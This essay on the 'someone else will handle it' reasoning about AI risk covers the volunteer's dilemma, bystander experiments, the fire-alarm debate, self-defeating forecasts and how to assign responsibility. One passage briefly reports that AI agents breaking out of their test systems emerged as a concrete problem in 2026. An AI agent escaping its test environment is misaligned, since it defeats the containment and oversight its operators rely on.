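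Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within five years, and an even chance that it will by 2038. On those figures, a remedy that takes eight years and is started in 2026 has very roughly a 1 in 3 chance of coming too late. Waiting five years to begin raises that chance to slightly more than half. The figures are also a reason not to drop slow projects in a panic. Ord reckons a book takes about five years to have much effect, so a 1 in 5 chance of being too late leaves it with 80% of its expected value.

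Hanson doubted that systems like today's could reach broad human-level ability within 20 years, but he told AI Impacts that if one assumed they could, he had no objection to Christiano's approach, which was designed for such systems. That assumption is still disputed. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely that scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach human-level ability, so some of today's safety research may not suit the systems that eventually do.

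But much of the work no longer depends on guessing at future designs. Even in 2019, Hanson thought it was a good time to work on concrete problems that people already had, such as hackers and deepfakes. AI agents that break out of their test systems became another such problem in the summer of 2026, and engineers can study the actual agents. Waiting still makes sense for a software fix that would take three months and depends on the details of a system nobody has built. International agreements take much longer. Governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. If they began today and took as long over AI, they would finish in 2039, a year after Ord's median date.

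## What happens when everyone expects someone else to act?

Robin Hanson thought that ten people might be enough to study AI's dangers for now, while everyone else did other work. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves open who the ten should be. Each qualified person could decide that ten others will probably come forward, and if all of them decide this, nobody will. The "someone will handle it" argument can therefore fail when everyone uses it, even if it would be sound for one person, because the "someone" has to be one of the people making it.

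### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) illustrates it with a broken traffic light on a busy road. One phone call to the authorities is enough, and every passing driver wants somebody to call, but each would rather another driver did it.

Suppose there are N people. Each gains b if anyone acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. They choose at the same time, without talking. Each person's best choice depends on what the others do. It is better to act if the others will do nothing, since b − c is more than nothing, and better to do nothing if someone else will act.

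Since the players are all alike, the natural solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing it. Acting and waiting must then be equally good on average, because otherwise everyone would choose the better option. Acting gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all the others wait too, in which case it gives nothing. The two are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is c/b.

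That chance has to be c/b however large the group is, so in a larger group each person must be more likely to wait. If q is the chance that one person waits, then q^(N − 1) = c/b. Nobody acts if the remaining person waits as well, which gives a probability of q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain, c/b is 0.2:

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
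|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | just under 20% |

The chance of failure rises quickly at first and then levels off at 20%. Diekmann also noticed that each player expects to gain only b − c, the same as they would get by making the phone call themselves, so nobody benefits from having 99 other potential helpers. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) found that failure still becomes more likely in larger groups when only one of the volunteers has to do the job.

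Even when the hazard could kill everyone, c/b may be well above 0.2, because one person may have little chance of removing the danger. If a career has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference, the expected gain from acting is a thousand times smaller than if success were certain. An optimist might reply that c/b is tiny because even a whole career is a small sacrifice compared with one's life, but that would be right if one person could certainly remove the danger.

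### What the game leaves out

Real groups have ways out of the dilemma. Their members can talk, and Diekmann found that the game has a definitive solution only when the players can communicate freely. Two drivers who stop at the same broken light can agree which of them will phone. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that differences between people also help, presumably because the person who can act most easily is the obvious one to do it.

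Some people also like being the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo put participants in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could give up a small sum so that the member without one ended up with as much as the volunteer. They had 30 seconds to decide, and only the first to volunteer paid. Someone who wanted to help only if nobody else did would have waited until the last moment, but many volunteered as soon as they could. Bergstrom and colleagues estimate that these "let-me-do-it" types made up 22% of participants when helping anonymously cost $1, and 15% when it cost $4. Public recognition raised the figures to 36% and 19%.

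If some people are eager to help, a larger group can be more likely to act. When 15% of people are eager, the chance that a group has no eager members is about 20% for a group of ten and 0.03% for a group of 50. Bergstrom and colleagues think this helps explain Wikipedia and blood donation, which would be hard to sustain if everyone helped only when they thought it necessary.

But they add that eager volunteers aren't enough when a task needs widespread participation. If a job needs 30 people out of 100 and only 15% are eager, it will almost never get done. Some tasks need everyone to take part. One researcher can discover and publish a safer way to test AI models, but the danger remains if a single developer ignores it. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all of them will is only 59%, and each additional developer lowers it.

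### Smoke in a waiting room

Psychologists began to study this kind of inaction after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. In the best-known experiment, Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while what looked like smoke poured into the room through a vent. They tried three arrangements:

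- Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- When a student sat with two actors who had instructions to ignore it, only 10% did.
- When three real students sat together, at least one of them reported it in three groups out of eight.

If the students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, all three would have ignored the smoke less than 2% of the time (0.25³), so at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups. Someone reported it in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

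A better explanation for the students' inaction is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The volunteer's dilemma explains it less well, because the smoke threatened the students themselves and reporting it took almost no effort. The students had no way of knowing that the smoke didn't come from a fire, but those who stayed tended to say afterwards that they hadn't thought it did.

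A second experiment comes closer to Diekmann's game. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, until one speaker seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the speaker was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. They called this diffusion of responsibility, because each person felt less responsible when others could act.

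If listeners act independently, the victim's chance of getting help is about the same whether one, two or five people are listening. One person alone helps with a probability of 85%. With two people who each help with a probability of 62%, the chance that at least one helps is 86%, and with five people at 31% each, it is 84%. The extra listeners make up for the large drop in each person's likelihood of helping.

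### Fights on camera

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander did something to help in 90.9% of them, and the rate did not differ detectably between the three countries. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

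The victims nearly always got some help, although roughly three-quarters of the bystanders gave none. On average, 16 bystanders were present and just under four helped. Interviewing them one by one could have given a reporter the impression of urban indifference.

Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture as help, which may make the figure seem too high, but the footage had no sound, so they could not hear anyone who shouted or said they were calling the police. The cameras covered city centres with many bars, so the rate could differ elsewhere. Earlier studies of assaults, based on police files or observers in bars, had found rates from 11% to 74%. The footage is probably better evidence, because witnesses easily miss what several people do in a chaotic few minutes.

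The findings on smoke and street fights are compatible if we separate the chance that a given person acts from the chance that anybody does. In the seizure experiment, a larger group made each person less likely to help but left the chance that somebody helped about the same. The smoke experiment had a worse result because the students could see one another, and each student's apparent calm made the others calmer. A street fight is hard to mistake for anything else. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even encourage them.

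A new technological hazard is usually like the smoke at first, because the evidence is ambiguous, experts watch other experts, and anyone who raises the alarm may look foolish. After a serious accident, it becomes more like the fight, and many people step in. The camera study therefore gives us reason to expect people to respond to a visible disaster, but much less reason to expect them to do the research beforehand, which has to begin while the evidence is still unclear.

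Philpot and colleagues also measured whether people tried to help, which is different from succeeding. The people who watched a police officer kill George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 pleaded with the officer to stop and filmed him. They had noticed the danger and wanted to prevent it, but had no authority over the officer.

### Does anyone need a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can.) He argued that visible smoke is a better sign of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because, once the alarm rings, everyone knows that leaving is acceptable and knows that everyone else knows it, so they aren't embarrassed to go.

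Yudkowsky thought that people who put off work on AI safety were waiting for an alarm of this kind, and that none would come. Sceptics could always dispute an impressive result by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far off it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

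He suggested a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine having the same beliefs about AI, but knowing that everyone else shares those beliefs and thinks it right to act on them. If acting would then feel much easier, their hesitation came from fear of what others would think, and more evidence about AI won't remove it. He also thought that anyone planning to start later should have a schedule of what they would do and when. Hanson's small group and its tracking system partly meet this requirement, but many people who say "later" have no such plan.

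Katja Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but doubted that they need an alarm to act. Alarms don't even work very well for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, and quite a few assumed that someone would come and lead them out if it mattered, which is the same assumption behind the "someone will handle it" argument.

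Grace thinks that concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and "brave people calling the problem early and eating the potential embarrassment". Each person who speaks makes it a little easier for the next. Societies came to worry about the ozone layer, climate change and recombinant DNA in this way, with no single moment when worrying became respectable. On this view, people can choose when to join in rather than having to act at once or wait for ever, and they should probably join earlier than feels comfortable, to correct for the general bias towards looking calm.

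Events since 2017 fit Grace's account better. AI researchers, governments and the public have all grown more worried gradually, and no single event persuaded everybody. But Yudkowsky was right that forecasters would keep disagreeing. He imagined sceptics shortly before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and serious forecasters still differ by decades about when AGI will come.

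Grace's account doesn't imply that people will respond in time, and she admits that the process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge". Suppose the evidence justifies action ten years before a hazard does serious harm, and the remedy takes eight years. If embarrassment delays the response by three years, the remedy will arrive a year late, even though people responded without an alarm.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

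Forecasts can also change how much effort people make, and so whether the forecasts come true. A prediction of disaster may frighten people into preventing it, as some predictions about the year 2000 bug perhaps did. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, warned against relaxing on the grounds that people usually avert disasters, since "if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions."

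For example, suppose a hazard has a 30% chance of ending in disaster if everybody believes that it is safe. Each ten percentage points of risk in an official forecast, which everyone trusts, prompt enough extra work to remove five points. If the forecast is f, the actual risk is then

30% − f/2.

If the forecasters announce that there is no risk, the risk is 30%. If they announce 40%, people work so hard that it falls to 10%. Both forecasts are wrong because people believe them. Only a forecast of 20% comes true, since it prompts enough work to cut the risk from 30% to 20%. Forecasters who started at 30% and revised their figure after each response would go to 15%, then 22.5%, then about 19%, and soon settle close to 20%.

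As a reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out, a stable forecast like this exists whenever the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist if people respond all at once. Suppose a government will pay for a safety programme only if the forecast is at least 20%, and the programme would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. A forecast of 20% or more would then reduce the risk to 10%, and a lower forecast would leave it at 30%, so no forecast can be right.

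The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecasters can say that the risk is 30% without the programme and 10% with it, and both statements remain true whatever the government decides. This also lets the government see what the programme would achieve, which a single number doesn't. The essay suggests that climate scientists face this difficulty when they speak in public, because a forecast that allows for future cuts in emissions might weaken the concern that leads to those cuts.

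In the first example, the stable forecast gives an 80% chance that the hazard will be handled. Like Shah's 95% estimate for AI, that figure already accounts for the work people will do, so it is no reason to stop that work. One person leaving or one hopeful remark on an internet forum makes little difference. The effect matters when the forecast's audience is a legislature deciding whether to fund inspectors, or a whole profession deciding what to train for.

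Most forecasts don't do this harm. In the essay's example, a star footballer keeps trying to score even when his team is the favourite. He knows the forecast assumes he will play as usual, and scoring goals is his job.

### Giving someone the job

First-aid instructors tell students to point at one person in the crowd and ask that person to call an ambulance, instead of shouting for somebody to do it. In Diekmann's game, this means that ten people no longer have to guess about one another, because one acts and the other nine correctly expect it. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, since the chosen person knows that nobody else will step in. The game has one such equilibrium for each player, but its rules don't determine which player acts.

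The body chosen to handle a technological hazard needs a duty to act, a budget that covers the cost, and enough knowledge to recognise the danger and deal with it. The search for dangerous asteroids shows what happens when one of these is missing. In 1998 NASA took on the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and reached it only a few years late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had the duty and the expertise, but for most of that time it lacked the money for a space telescope designed for the job, and by the deadline it had found less than half.

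Giving a job to an unreliable agency can make failure more likely than having no agency at all. With ten people and c/b at 0.2, the chance that nobody acts is 17%. Suppose a government gives the job to an agency that will succeed 70% of the time, and the ten people all stand down. The chance of failure rises to 30%. If they knew this, each would do better to act, since a 30% chance of losing b is worse than giving up a fifth of it. But they will stand down if they believe the agency is more than 80% reliable, and its name and official seal may be enough to persuade them. Before the Grenfell fire, residents of tower blocks had good reason to assume that the department responsible for building regulations had dealt with flammable cladding.

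So a named body also needs someone outside it who can check its work and say publicly when it is failing. The body must have authority over the people causing the hazard, or it will be unable to stop them, like the bystanders in Minneapolis.

Responsibility for advanced AI is still divided between developers and governments. Developers have most of the knowledge and money but profit from continuing to build it, and governments' legal powers are unsettled. It isn't clear who would have to act, or what the law would require them to do, if an American official examining a new model found something alarming next month.
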